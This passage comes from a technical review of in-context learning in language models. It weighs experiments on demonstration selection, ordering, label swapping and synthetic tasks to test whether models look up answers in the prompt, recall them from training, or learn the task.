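5. Put them in the prompt, nearest first or nearest last, and add the query.

Liu and colleagues put the nearest example first by default. *STAYKATE* (2024), a variant for scientific text that adds some fixed representative examples, puts it last, right before the query.

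On 100 factual questions from the Natural Questions dataset, GPT-3 gave exactly the right answer 46% of the time with the ten examples nearest to the question and 31% with the ten farthest. On the full test set, with 64 examples, choosing them with the best encoder instead of at random raised the score from 28.6% to 41.6%. The score also rose as the pool grew from 1,000 examples to 70,000, presumably because a larger pool contains closer matches. On TriviaQA, however, a general-purpose encoder did slightly worse than random selection (57.5% against 59.2%), and only an encoder tuned to compare sentences did better (62.4%). So the benefit depends on how the encoder measures similarity, which may differ from how GPT-3 does.

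Two of the questions in Liu and colleagues' paper suggest that similar examples can help in different ways. One asks which garden the Mughal Gardens of Rashtrapati Bhavan, in Delhi, imitate. The retrieved examples included nearly the same question, with the answer "The Persian style of architecture", and GPT-3 answered "The Persian gardens", apparently by looking up the answer in the context. Another question asks where the Dewey decimal system came from. The retrieved examples asked where the formula for the area of a circle came from (Archimedes) and where the name Jack Russell came from (Reverend John Russell). GPT-3 answered "Melvil Dewey", whereas with random examples it had answered "the library of Congress". The name Melvil was not in the examples shown, so it must have come from the model's weights. The examples seem to have indicated that the answer should be a person, as task inference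 would predict.

### A bound on the retrieval error

Zhao tried to explain which demonstrations help by working out how far the output of an attention step can be from the right one. Suppose the context supplies $M$ patterns to compare with the query vector $q$, and $t$ of them are copies of the same pattern $z$. The ideal output is a target $z^*$, which may not be in the context at all. This makes the result a better fit for ordinary prompts than Ramsauer and colleagues' theorem, which covers the recall of a stored item. The bound is

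$$
\lVert q_{\text{new}}-z^*\rVert\;\le\;\lVert z^*-z\rVert+\beta\,\lVert z_{\max}\rVert,\qquad \beta\ \text{grows roughly as}\ e^{-b\delta}\,\frac{M}{t}
$$

Here $q_{\text{new}}$ is the output and $z_{\max}$ is the longest pattern. The gap $\delta$ is the dot product of $q$ with $z$ minus the largest dot product of $q$ with any other pattern. As before, $b$ is the sharpness of retrieval.

Zhao calls $\lVert z^*-z\rVert$, the distance from the target to the best pattern in the context, the instance error. Increasing the sharpness can't reduce it. The other term is the contextual error, which comes from interference by the other patterns. Softmax gives each other pattern at most $e^{-b\delta}$ times the weight of one copy of $z$, so the $M-t$ other patterns get at most $e^{-b\delta}(M-t)/t$ times the weight of all the copies.

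For example, using the three patterns from the theory section, suppose the input is (0.8, 0.6) and the target is exactly (1, 0), so there is no instance error. The next-best pattern is (0, 1), and the gap is 0.2. At $b=8$, the other patterns get 17% of the weight and the output misses the target by 0.24. Adding a second copy of (1, 0) to the context reduces the miss to 0.13, while adding a second copy of (0, 1) instead increases it to 0.41.

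More demonstrations can therefore help or hurt, depending on what they add. Zhao also uses the bound to explain why random selection works with enough demonstrations. The most common pattern in a random sample should resemble the most common one in the whole task if the sample is large, but may not if it is small. The task's most common pattern is often reasonably close to the target.

Reordering the patterns does not change the bound. Zhao acknowledges that ignoring order is a limitation, as is the focus on a single attention layer. The bound is only an upper limit on the error, so a prompt with a higher bound can still produce a smaller error.

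### One set for every query

If instance error matters, a good demonstration has a pattern close to the target. Zhao could not measure this distance inside the model, so the proposed method, active selection, estimates it from the model's performance. It tests each candidate example as the only demonstration and averages the model's performance on about 100 other training cases. The K examples with the best averages become the demonstrations for every query.

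Zhao compared active selection with random and similarity-based selection on parsing and on multiple-choice medical exams. Parsing means dividing a sentence into nested phrases. Its score, F1, combines the share of the model's phrases that are correct with the share of the correct phrases that it found. The parsing datasets were the Penn Treebank, which contains general English, and CRAFT, which contains biomedical articles. The parsing results below are for Codex, an OpenAI model for code, with 20 demonstrations. For the medical exams, MedQA and MedMCQA, Zhao tested GPT-3.5 with five demonstrations.

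| Demonstrations | Penn Treebank (F1) | CRAFT (F1) | MedQA (% right) | MedMCQA (% right) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 43.45 | 41.59 |
| Random | 71.23 | 58.44 | 60.01 | 54.59 |
| Most similar in meaning to the query | 72.11 | 57.36 | 60.33 | 56.14 |
| Active selection | 73.92 | 62.98 | 62.51 | 59.86 |

These results fit poorly with the paper's argument for memory retrieval. If the model answers by finding the stored item most like the query, demonstrations chosen for that query should do much better than one set used for every query. But the best method didn't take the query into account, and choosing demonstrations to match the query barely helped on two of the datasets and hurt on CRAFT.

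Zhao replies that similarity has to be measured in the space where the model compares patterns, and that two texts with similar meanings may have different patterns for the task. This is plausible for parsing. "The cell divides" has the same topic as "Cells, once they have copied their DNA, divide" but the same structure as "The dog barks". An encoder trained on meaning would match it with the other sentence about cells, even though the sentence about the dog would be the better example for parsing.

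The reply also makes the theory very hard to refute, because whenever similar examples don't help, one can say that the encoder measured the wrong similarity. A proper test would take the patterns from the model's own key and query vectors and check whether closeness between them predicts which demonstrations help. Active selection doesn't do this. An example with a high average may have a common pattern, but it may also show the bracket notation clearly, which would help with any sentence. Task inference explains the success of a fixed set more directly, because demonstrations that make the task clear for one query should make it clear for the rest.

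Zhao also tried an oracle that used the right answers to find the training examples that worked best as the only demonstration for each query. With one such example, the model did better than with any other method tested, but adding the next-best examples lowered the score immediately. Zhao suggests that the extra examples increased the contextual error. Another explanation is that choosing the best of many trials partly selects for luck. When the model was close to choosing between two answers, a demonstration may have happened to produce the right one, and almost any addition to the prompt could change it back.

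Similarity selection can also be combined with a fixed set. In *Large Language Models are Demonstration Pre-Selectors for Themselves*, Jin, Wu and colleagues (2025) first reduce the pool to examples that are representative for a particular model. They keep an example if showing it lets the model answer others correctly, and drop the examples it makes unnecessary. Removing over 20% of the pool this way generally didn't hurt performance, and choosing the most similar of the remaining examples could outperform more elaborate selection methods. An example's general usefulness and its similarity to the query therefore both seem to matter.

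### Similarity selection in newer models

Newer models still benefit from similar demonstrations, though the benefit varies widely. Kweon, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Topic Coverage-based Demonstration Retrieval for In-Context Learning*, compared selection methods on six datasets. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Word overlap means BM25, a standard search formula that gives rare shared words more weight.

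| Dataset | Random | Word overlap | Embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 63.5 | 64.1 | 65.6 |
| SciQ (science questions) | 92.0 | 92.3 | 92.9 |
| QNLI (does a sentence answer a question?) | 72.8 | 75.7 | 78.0 |
| MNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | 46.4 | 50.8 | 66.3 |
| MedMCQA (medical exams) | 59.2 | 61.6 | 67.9 |
| Law | 93.6 | 94.7 | 96.3 |

On average, choosing examples by embedding similarity beat choosing them at random by 6.6 points, and by 7.8 points for Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters. These gains are useful, but they come mostly from a few datasets, and the largest, on MNLI, may be due in large part to weak random prompts. In *Easier to Judge than to Find*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave a similar Llama model one random demonstration for each of MNLI's three labels, and it was right 66.9% of the time, about as often as Kweon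 and colleagues' model was with similarity selection. The comparison is rough because the prompts and exact models differ.

Across five classification datasets, Wang and colleagues found that choosing examples by word overlap raised Llama's average accuracy only from 73.3% to 74.8%, and lowered accuracy slightly on two of the datasets. Their own method reached 77.6% without searching for similar examples. It draws random sets with one example per label and uses the first set that a small trained network predicts will lead the model to succeed. They also found that the choice of examples matters much more for some queries than for others. The model answers some queries correctly with nearly any random set, some with only a few sets, and some with almost none.

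Song, Li and Xu (2026), in *Can Jev Improve Demonstration Retrieval for In-Context Learning?*, retrieve the 20 examples nearest to the query, then ask a decision model, which outputs the probability of a yes or no, whether each would be useful. Using the eight highest-rated examples instead of the eight nearest raised average accuracy by 3.3 to 6.3 points in two small models with 1 and 1.7 billion parameters. They conclude that the most similar examples are not always the most informative. But the decision model is larger than the models it helps, and it sees each candidate's label along with the query. It could therefore work out the answer itself and favor examples labeled with that answer, which would give the small model a hint.

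Similar demonstrations can also make a model less accurate. *Don't Take Things Out of Context* (2025) reports that for school mathematics problems with worked solutions, similar demonstrations were not reliably better than random ones and were sometimes clearly worse. Lookup can explain the harm, since a problem with nearly the same wording usually has different numbers and a different answer, but it can't explain how the model solves the problems it gets right.

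Kweon and colleagues' own method chooses demonstrations that together cover the topics a question needs, especially topics on which the model is weak. For Llama, it beat embedding similarity on all six datasets, by 1.3 to 3.4 points. This is hard to reconcile with a simple vote. In Zhao's bound, more copies of a good pattern always reduce the error, so near-duplicates of the best match should help. The advantage of coverage suggests that on these tasks demonstrations mainly contribute information and a second copy adds little.

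### Reordering the same examples

The order of the examples made little difference to GPT-3's scores in Liu and colleagues' experiment. On Natural Questions, GPT-3 scored between 41.6% and 42.8% across five orders of the retrieved examples, lowest with the nearest examples first and highest with them last. On two other datasets, putting the nearest first worked slightly better.

Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, got very different results with random examples. They put four labelled sentences from film reviews in all 24 possible orders and tested GPT-2 and GPT-3 models of several sizes. Some orders gave over 85% accuracy and others about 50%, which is no better than guessing. The largest GPT-3 was very stable on this task, but its scores had a standard deviation of 7.3 points when it sorted sentences into subjective and objective.

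Orders that worked well for one model did not necessarily work well for another. One order gave 88.7% accuracy with the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 but 51.6% with the next smaller version. Across all 24 orders, the rankings for the smaller and larger GPT-3 had a correlation of just 0.05. So a simple rule such as "the last example counts most" cannot hold for every model, because the same orders would then have worked well for all of them.

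Most of the bad orders made the model give nearly every input the same label. Correcting the output probabilities for this bias raised accuracy considerably, but results still varied a lot between orders. So the effect of order comes partly from a general preference for one label, which does not depend on how well any demonstration matches the query.

Recent models are still sensitive to the order of their examples. In *Order Matters*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested models with 0.5 to 27 billion parameters, along with GPT-5 nano, the smallest version of GPT-5. For each task, they drew ten sets of demonstrations and put each set in ten orders. The standard deviation of accuracy averaged about 2.0 percentage points across orders of the same set and 2.3 across sets in a fixed order. Order had the larger effect in GPT-5 nano (2.3 points against 2.0), while the choice of set had the larger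 effect in the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 (2.6 against 1.6). The choice of set mattered more when the model had to write out a solution than when it had to choose a label.

This comparison may still understate the effect of order. If no set were better than any other on average, but performance depended on the exact sequence of demonstrations, changing the set would also change the sequence, and the two standard deviations would be equal. We would therefore expect a ratio close to one even if the choice of set had no effect of its own. On the other hand, all the sets were random, so the result does not show that order matters as much as choosing examples similar to the query.

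Li and colleagues found good orders by testing up to 128 of them on a separate set of questions. For classification, the order chosen this way reached about 99% of the accuracy of the best order in hindsight. But the best order for one set of mathematics problems was no better than average on another, so there seems to be no order that is good in general.

A model that looks up its answer among stored patterns could still be sensitive to the order of its demonstrations. In a transformer, each demonstration can attend only to the text before it, so the third demonstration's keys and values depend on the first two but not on the fourth. Moving a demonstration therefore changes the stored patterns as well as their positions. The idealized memory in Zhao's equations isn't sensitive to order, because its patterns don't depend on that order. Order effects count against that idealization, but they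 don't favor the rival views, which in their simplest forms also don't account for order.

### Prompts with hundreds of demonstrations

Choosing and ordering demonstrations matters less when the prompt contains hundreds or thousands of them. Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues (2024) studied this in *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models*, mainly using versions of Llama 2 that could read up to 80,000 tokens. In one of their datasets, Banking-77, the model sorts customers' messages into 77 types, such as "lost or stolen card". Choosing demonstrations by word overlap instead of at random raised accuracy by 51.5 points with one demonstration, but by only 4.9 points with 1,500.

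The large gain with one demonstration comes partly from the labels. A random demonstration has the right label about once in 77 times, while a similar message often has it, so the model can do well just by repeating the label it is shown. With 1,500 random demonstrations, every label has probably appeared several times and the prompt very likely contains some close matches. Bertsch and colleagues suggest that attention then finds these matches, as the search formula did when it selected demonstrations.

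They tested this idea by dividing the demonstrations into blocks and letting each demonstration attend only to its own block, the two before it and the first block in the prompt. The query could still attend to every demonstration. If the model needed to combine all the demonstrations into one complex rule before reading the query, this restriction should have greatly reduced its performance. But with blocks of 50 demonstrations, it kept 95% of its normal performance on Banking-77. Adding more blocks also improved accuracy considerably, even though each demonstration could still attend to no more of the others than before.

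This is some of the best evidence for lookup in pretrained models, but it is less decisive than Bertsch and colleagues suggest. With blocks of 50, a demonstration can still draw on as many as 199 others, which is plenty to work out the task. The result is evidence against a fit that needs many rounds of correction across the whole set, but not against a single step of gradient descent, because the query's position can add up the contributions from all the demonstrations by itself.

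With blocks of fewer than ten demonstrations, performance on Banking-77 fell almost to zero. A pure memory should be able to store demonstrations separately, so the model apparently needs to process several together before they become useful. Some of the drop, however, may come from forcing an unfamiliar attention pattern on the model. Sorting the demonstrations by label supports the same conclusion. On a dataset with 151 labels, grouping 1,169 demonstrations this way lowered performance by 25.7 points. The sorted prompt contained the same pairs for the model to look up, but most demonstrations now had only neighbors with the same label. Bertsch and colleagues infer that a demonstration becomes more informative when the model reads it near examples with other labels.

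Random reordering, by contrast, changed less than half as many of the model's answers with 1,000 demonstrations as with ten. Lu and colleagues had found that adding demonstrations did not reliably reduce the effect of order in GPT-2, but GPT-2 could read only about a thousand tokens.

Random selection also has a practical advantage in long prompts. A model can process a fixed set of demonstrations once and reuse the stored keys and values for every query, but it has to process a new set if the demonstrations are chosen for each query. *Selecting Demonstrations for Many-Shot In-Context Learning via Gradient Matching* (2025) notes this conflict and reports that existing work with many demonstrations had chosen them at random. Golchin and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Compute-Optimal Many-Shot In-Context Learning*, combine a large, reusable random set with a few demonstrations similar to the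 query. With Google's Gemini Pro and Flash models, this consistently did better than random selection alone. So similarity still helps in long prompts, and a few well-chosen demonstrations provide most of the benefit.

### Why a similar example helps

Lookup in the context predicts the gains from similar demonstrations, but so does nearly every other account. Kernel regression gives nearby examples more weight by definition. A learning algorithm fits a function better where it has more data. Under task inference, similar examples show which version of the task applies, as they seem to have done for the Dewey question.

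Shared labels are an even simpler explanation. Similar reviews often have the same sentiment, so choosing demonstrations similar to the test review can fill the prompt with the correct label. A model that ignored the content of the demonstrations and gave their most common label would then appear to have excellent recall.

Liu and colleagues included a baseline that helps separate these explanations. They had GPT-3 classify long film reviews after three labelled sentences from a different dataset, and recorded the majority label of those three sentences as the baseline.

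| How the three demonstrations were chosen | Majority label is right | GPT-3 is right |
|---|---|---|
| At random | – | 88.0% |
| By a general-purpose encoder | 50.2% | 92.0% |
| By an encoder trained on sentiment | 92.5% | 93.4% |

The labels of the examples selected by the sentiment encoder largely reveal the answer, since predicting the most common label among them is nearly as accurate as using GPT-3. But shared labels can't explain the gain from the general-purpose encoder, because the labels of its examples predicted the answer no better than chance and GPT-3 still improved by 4 points over random selection.

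Pure lookup can't explain this result either. If each of the three labels is right half the time, independently of the others, all three are wrong in one prompt out of eight. A model that could only copy labels from the prompt would be right at most 87.5% of the time, and less if similar sentences tend to share a label. GPT-3 scored higher, so it must sometimes have given a label that no demonstration had. It could do so because it had already learned what "positive" and "negative" mean.

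A better experiment varies similarity and the correctness of the labels separately. Lyu, Min and colleagues (2022) did this in *Z-ICL* with GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. They chose demonstrations either at random or by similarity to the query, and gave them correct or random labels. With random demonstrations, whether the labels were correct hardly mattered. On customer reviews, for example, accuracy was 84.4% with correct labels and 82.3% with random ones, in line with *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022), which had found differences of only about 1 point. With similar demonstrations, random labels lowered accuracy much more. Lookup predicts this interaction, because a wrong label matters more on a demonstration that gets more weight.

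Lyu and colleagues call this the copying effect. They also tested an extreme case by putting the query itself among the demonstrations. When this copy had the wrong label, GPT-J gave that label 73.9% of the time, and the larger GPT-NeoX 81.7% of the time. With ordinary demonstrations, GPT-J gets only about 16% of these reviews wrong, so a single mislabelled copy changed most of its answers.

Their scoring method probably makes copying look stronger than it would in normal use. They chose the label that made the review most probable, rather than the label that was most probable after the review. The prompt already contains the same review right next to one of the labels, so an induction head would make every word of the review more probable after that label. This is still lookup in the context, but the model has a whole review to copy instead of one word.

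They wanted to help models without using any labelled data, so they took sentences similar to the query from a large collection of text and labelled them at random. On customer reviews, GPT-J was less accurate with these demonstrations (62.1%) than with none (73.2%). To stop the copying, they replaced each retrieved sentence with one next to it in the original text, which was usually on the same subject but less similar to the query. They also replaced the labels in the demonstrations with synonyms, so that the prompt used "good" and "bad" while the model had to choose between "great" and "terrible". With both changes, accuracy rose to 80.1%.

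The synonyms were still assigned at random, so they provided no better evidence about how to judge a review. If the model inferred its rule from the meaning of the labels, the synonyms should have misled it about as much as the original labels did. But the demonstrations no longer contained the words "great" and "terrible" for it to copy. In a separate comparison, even unrelated random words worked better than the original labels, though not as well as synonyms. This strongly suggests that copying the label words caused much of the damage.

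However, copying doesn't completely override what the model already knows. In a similar experiment in *Unveiling In-Context Learning* (2024), one of the six demonstrations was the query with a wrong label. The models did worse than with no similar example, but they did not always adopt the wrong label. This roughly fits Wang and Sato's formula for small models, which adds a score from the context to a score from the weights, since the two scores favor different answers here.

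A cleaner version of the experiment would use nonsense labels, so that the weights favored neither answer, and the same number of demonstrations for each label, so that counting labels wouldn't help. It would then change the label of one demonstration. In the foo/bar example from the beginning, the pasta line got 61% of the attention and the waiter line 22%. Under lookup, changing the pasta line's label to "foo" would cut the share for "bar" from 83% to 22% and flip the answer. If the waiter line were relabeled instead, "bar" would keep 61% and still win. Under task inference with a short list of possible rules, the two changes should have the same effect, because one wrong label is equally strong evidence against the right rule wherever it appears. A flexible learning algorithm would be harder to distinguish from lookup, because it also relies mainly on the examples near the query.

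## Behavioural tests of recall against learning

The best-known label experiments change all the labels in a prompt at once. They date from 2022 and 2023 and used models that are now obsolete, so their scores are of historical interest, but later studies still use their designs.

### Random labels

In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min and colleagues tested six models, the largest of them GPT-3, on up to 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets. Each prompt had 16 demonstrations. Replacing every label with a random one from the same set lowered scores by only 0 to 5 points, with an average loss of 2.6 points for classification and 1.7 for multiple choice.

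If the models were looking up answers in the context, random labels would make their accuracy collapse. When a task has two labels, a random one is right half the time, so the demonstrations' labels contain no information about the query. Since accuracy did not collapse, the models must have learned in training which texts count as positive, and used the demonstrations for something else.

Replacing the demonstrated inputs with random sentences from unrelated text lowered performance by 3 to 16 points in most of the set-ups tested. Using random English words as labels lowered it by 5 to 16 points when the model had to produce the label itself. Adding more than about eight demonstrations hardly helped, whether the labels were correct or random. These results fit task inference, since a few demonstrations are enough to show what kind of text to expect and which answers are allowed.

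However, some of these models were barely better than guessing on many datasets even with correct labels, so random labels could not lower their accuracy much. Min and colleagues also chose their demonstrations at random, which leaves few close matches for lookup to use. When the demonstrations resembled the query, wrong labels hurt performance much more in Lyu and colleagues' experiment, and *Active Learning Principles for In-Context Learning with Large Language Models* (2023) reports a significant drop on almost all of its datasets. The random-label results therefore support recall from the weights for familiar tasks with familiar label words, but they don't show that models ignore the labels.

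### Exchanged and arbitrary labels

A model cannot learn a rule from random labels because they follow none, whereas exchanged labels follow a rule that contradicts what the model learned in training. *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (Wei and colleagues, 2023) used exchanged labels on six two-label tasks, with 16 demonstrations per label. In the sentiment task, for example, every positive text was labelled "negative" and every negative text "positive". Answers were scored against the original labels, so a model that followed the prompt would score below 50%.

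When the labels were swapped, the accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%. If it had followed the swapped labels as accurately as the original ones, it would have scored 9.7%, so its accuracy fell by about five-sixths of the drop expected from a full switch. The original GPT-3 models fell only to about 50%, which means they stopped relying on the labels' usual meanings without adopting the new ones. Google's PaLM fell as low as 31%, but versions of PaLM tuned to follow instructions never did worse than guessing.

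Wei and colleagues also replaced the labels with "foo" and "bar". The largest models lost little accuracy, while small ones lost a lot. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, PaLM scored close to chance with 8 or 62 billion parameters and well above it with 540 billion. With these labels, instruction tuning raised the smallest PaLM's average accuracy by 9.6 points, although it had made the models worse at following exchanged labels.

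Nearly every model did better with arbitrary labels than with exchanged ones. Wang and Sato's formula, which adds scores from the context and the weights, suggests why. Suppose that for a happy review, training favors "positive" by 3 nats and the exchanged demonstrations favor "negative" by 2, so the model still answers "positive". With "foo" and "bar", training favors neither label, and the same 2 nats from the context give the right label a probability of 88%. A model that sticks to the usual meanings may therefore still be looking up labels in the context, but too weakly to change its answer.

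Measuring probabilities as well as accuracy can reveal such weak effects. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (Kossen, Gal and Rainforth, 2023) measured both in Llama and Falcon models, and found that exchanging the labels usually made predictions significantly worse.

Later studies of small models seem to disagree. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, tested eight open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters on eight tasks and reports that they never overrode the labels' usual meanings. But *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) reports that all its models, including two with under 1.5 billion parameters, learned swapped labels on text-comprehension tasks.

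The two studies probably conflict less than they seem to. Even random guesses would sometimes match a swapped label, so a rate of exactly zero must refer to something stricter than occasional agreement. Krishna Kumar found that models could agree more with the prompt's labels, but only by becoming less accurate. The other study measured improvement with more demonstrations, and a model can improve a lot without reliably following the swapped labels.

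The number of demonstrations a model needs is also informative. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) describes a model that learned exchanged labels for financial news, but only after many more demonstrations than it needed to adopt a persona. A formula for updating beliefs predicted the probability of the exchanged label with a correlation of 0.96 on held-out data. Sharp lookup does not easily explain this slow switch, because when all the demonstrations follow the same rule, a few should favour the exchanged label nearly as strongly as many. The switch would be slow if the model gradually accumulated evidence for a task that training made improbable, although lookup with diffuse attention would also strengthen as the prompt filled up.

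The results with swapped and arbitrary labels rule out pure recall from the weights in large models, because the answer depends on pairings that exist only in the prompt. These results support lookup, but they also support the learning algorithm view and any version of task inference that includes "the same task with the labels swapped" among the possible tasks.

### Recognizing a task and learning one

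Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, turned these designs into a general distinction. Task recognition is the ability to identify a task from the demonstrations without using the information about which input goes with which label. In symbols, a model that only recognizes tasks satisfies

$$
p\big(y\mid x,\{(x_i,y_i)\}\big)=p\big(y\mid x,\{x_i\},\{y_i\}\big)
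$$

The model has input-label pairs on the left, but only unpaired inputs and labels on the right. Task learning is the ability to learn a new mapping from the pairs.

Pan and colleagues measured recognition with random labels and learning with abstract labels, which were numbers, letters or symbols. They reassigned the abstract labels for each query because even "0" had a negative connotation. Across 16 datasets and three families of models, accuracy with random labels stayed roughly flat as model size and the number of demonstrations increased, while accuracy with abstract labels rose with both. With eight randomly labeled demonstrations, the smallest GPT-3, with 350 million parameters, was about 10 points better than guessing. With 16 demonstrations, the largest GPT-3 and a 66-billion-parameter OPT model did as well with abstract labels as with ordinary, correct ones.

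The same GPT-3 never adopted the exchanged labels in Wei and colleagues' experiment. It could learn new labels when they didn't conflict with its training, as we would expect from a sum of two scores.

The prompts with abstract labels also left out the natural-language wording that identified the task, which may partly explain why small models did badly on them. More importantly for the conjecture, "task learning" covers more than the learning algorithm view. It also includes looking up the label of a similar demonstration, because that uses the pairs too. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that a model might map the new labels back to concepts from pretraining, which would make its task learning an advanced kind of recognition.

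There is some evidence that the two abilities are separate. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, followed both through pretraining and found that they competed, and that in-context learning was worse when the competition was stronger. Competition would be odd if one mechanism produced both. This gives some support to the two-part picture, in which the weights supply the meaning of a review and the context supplies its label, but it doesn't show how the model uses the context.

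### Patterns that cannot be in the training data

A more direct way to rule out recall from the weights is to build prompts from random tokens. In *Illusion or Algorithm?*, Niu, Dutta and colleagues (2025) tested several Llama models this way, along with Pythia, a family of open models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. In the simplest task, the prompt contains a random sequence, some other random tokens, and then the same sequence without its last token, which the model has to supply. Every Pythia model with at least 410 million parameters got this right 93% to 100% of the time.

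This is the repetition test for induction heads, and success on it requires lookup in the context. Niu and colleagues found that accuracy depends on which tokens are repeated, whereas Olsson and colleagues had described the heads as completing such patterns whatever the tokens are. Niu and colleagues used a token's position in the model's vocabulary list as a rough measure of its rarity, since common tokens tend to come first. In the largest Pythia model, accuracy tended to be lower for tokens later in the list, with a correlation of −0.76. The gap between common and rare tokens narrowed early in training and then persisted.

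Niu and colleagues take this as evidence against a symbolic algorithm, which would treat all tokens alike. An associative memory need not, because it matches vectors, and training gives a model few chances to learn distinct vectors for rare tokens. If two rare tokens have similar keys, they interfere with each other, just as similar patterns do in a Hopfield network. The decline is therefore roughly what the conjecture would predict, but one could have guessed without it that models handle rare tokens badly.

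Their harder tasks changed the pattern in other ways. These are the results for the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model:

| Task | Easy version | Hard version |
|---|---|---|
| Complete a repeated sequence of ten tokens | 99.9% with no gap before the last two tokens | 70.7% with ten random tokens in the gap, different each time |
| Label a sequence by which of two marker tokens it contains | 99.4% with no other tokens | 66.9% with ten irrelevant tokens |
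| Copy the token at a fixed position in a list of four | 90.1% for the last position | 22.4% for the second position |

The marker task is a small-scale version of the foo/bar reviews. A program that had found the rule would check for the marker and ignore everything else, whereas a memory that compares whole sequences would become less accurate as irrelevant tokens made the sequences less similar. The model's accuracy fell most of the way to 50%, the level expected from guessing between the two labels.

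The position task is difficult to explain as either learning or lookup. Any general learning algorithm would learn the rule easily, but the model shows no sign of having learned it for the second position, where choosing one of the four tokens at random would be right 25% of the time. Lookup doesn't explain why the model manages the first and last positions, because resemblance between random lists doesn't help to find the right token. The model seems to manage these positions because ordinary text has made them easy to pick out.

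These experiments are clearer evidence for lookup than any of the label experiments. They also show that lookup is a learned skill that can fail, and that these models had no general method for finding simple rules.

### Regression with and without names

Numerical prediction tasks offer another way to vary how much a model can recall. In *Learning vs Retrieval*, Nafar, Venable and Kordjamshidi (2024) asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 to estimate insurance costs, used-car prices and students' chances of admission to graduate school. Each demonstration gave up to three features and an outcome. One version of the prompt named the features and outcome, for example "mileage" and "used car price". Another called them "Feature 1" and "Output", and a third kept the names but replaced the outcomes with random numbers.

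With ten demonstrations, the real feature names helped a lot, and the models generally did better than ridge regression and a random forest (which averages many decision trees). With 100 demonstrations, named and disguised features gave about the same accuracy. Replacing the names with misleading ones, such as "married" for "smoker", had the same effect as disguising them.

So knowledge from training and information from the context can substitute for each other. The names indicate what sort of relationship to expect, and they matter less as the examples begin to show it. Task inference predicts this pattern directly, because prior knowledge counts for less as evidence accumulates. The other views need the further assumption that the model starts from its prior knowledge.

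The random outcomes gave the worst results, and adding more of them made the models perform even worse. This differs sharply from 2022, when random labels had little effect. A sentiment label only has to indicate a category the model already knows, whereas a price is a number the model has to estimate. Nafar and colleagues suggest that recall worked so well on the older tasks that it hid any learning from the labels.

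However, disguising the names may not fully prevent recall. With disguised names, the benefit of extra features didn't match their real importance, except in the admissions data, which the models were least likely to have seen in training. The models may have recalled the datasets from the numbers themselves. Their estimates also rose when the examples were sorted by ascending outcome and fell when the order was descending, because the models were partly continuing a sequence instead of relating outcomes to features.

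Akata, Voudouris and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models*, avoided known datasets by drawing random functions from Gaussian processes. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions, with a kernel that determines how quickly the values at two points become unrelated as the points move apart. If the kernel is known, the best prediction is

$$
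\hat y=k_*^{\top}(K+\sigma^2 I)^{-1}y
$$

Here $y$ lists the demonstrated outputs, $k_*$ gives each demonstrated input's similarity to the query, $K$ gives the similarities among the demonstrated inputs, and $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance. The formula is ridge regression with a general similarity measure in place of the dot product. It includes the inverse matrix that a simple memory lacks.

Three Qwen3 models with 8 to 32 billion parameters received up to 49 noisy examples of each function. The models' errors generally approached those of the ideal method and were well below those of a rule that copies the output of the nearest example. Akata and colleagues conclude that the models were not simply recalling information from the context.

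That is too strong, because copying the nearest output is a very weak form of lookup. In the reported settings, the functions and the noise both have a variance of 0.001. Even if the nearest example is in the same place as the query, both outputs contain noise, so copying has an average squared error of 0.002. Always guessing zero, the average value of the functions, has the same error. A model could therefore beat the nearest-neighbor rule while ignoring the examples, and a memory that averaged several neighbors would beat it easily. The model's approach to the ideal error is better evidence of something like regression, but testing the conjecture would require a comparison with ordinary kernel regression, which uses no inverse matrix.

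If anything, an analysis of the models' expectations suggests local retrieval. After a correction for a bias in the method, their predictions still best fitted functions whose values are related only over short distances, and a learner that expects such functions relies mostly on nearby examples. Further training on smooth functions shifted this expectation, so it isn't a fixed property of the architecture.

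Wei and colleagues also tried a numerical task. Each input was a list of 16 whole numbers, and the label depended on whether a weighted sum of them, with hidden weights, was above a threshold. OpenAI's largest Codex model was right 69% of the time with 32 demonstrations. But a simple outer-product memory can compare the query with the average example of each label, and this method should be right about three-quarters of the time on such data. The result is impressive for a model trained on text and code, but memory could account for it.

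The regression experiments count against the narrowest form of lookup, because pretrained models can clearly produce numbers that they didn't copy. The results favor task inference when the features have names, but experiments with unnamed features don't yet distinguish a learning algorithm from a memory that blends examples.

### A nearby example against the rule

In most of these tests, copying from a similar demonstration and following the rule lead to the same answer. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Copying to Composition*, built a task in which they conflict. A short version of their prompt looks like this:

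```
small dap = dap-il
big trum = trum-or
one fen = fen-um
many pab = pab-nak
small one gib = gib-il-um
small many vok = vok-il-nak
big one zud = zud-or-um
big many wug =
```

"Big" adds the ending "or" and "many" adds "nak", so the right answer is "wug-or-nak". Copying the ending of the closest example, "big one", gives "wug-or-um". The words and endings change with every prompt, so the model can't have stored the answer during training.

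Yang and colleagues tested 17 models and compared the probabilities of these two answers. Six models gave at least 70% of the combined probability to the copied answer, eight gave it at most 30%, and three were in between. A selection shows the range:

| Model | Share of probability for the copied answer | Right answer ranked first of four | Right answer written without a list of choices |
|---|---|---|---|
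| Pythia 12B | 80% | 7% | 3% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 73% | 12% | 5% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 50% | 34% | 6% |
| OLMo-2 7B | 21% | 69% | 30% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 9% | 86% | 43% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0% | 100% | 93% |

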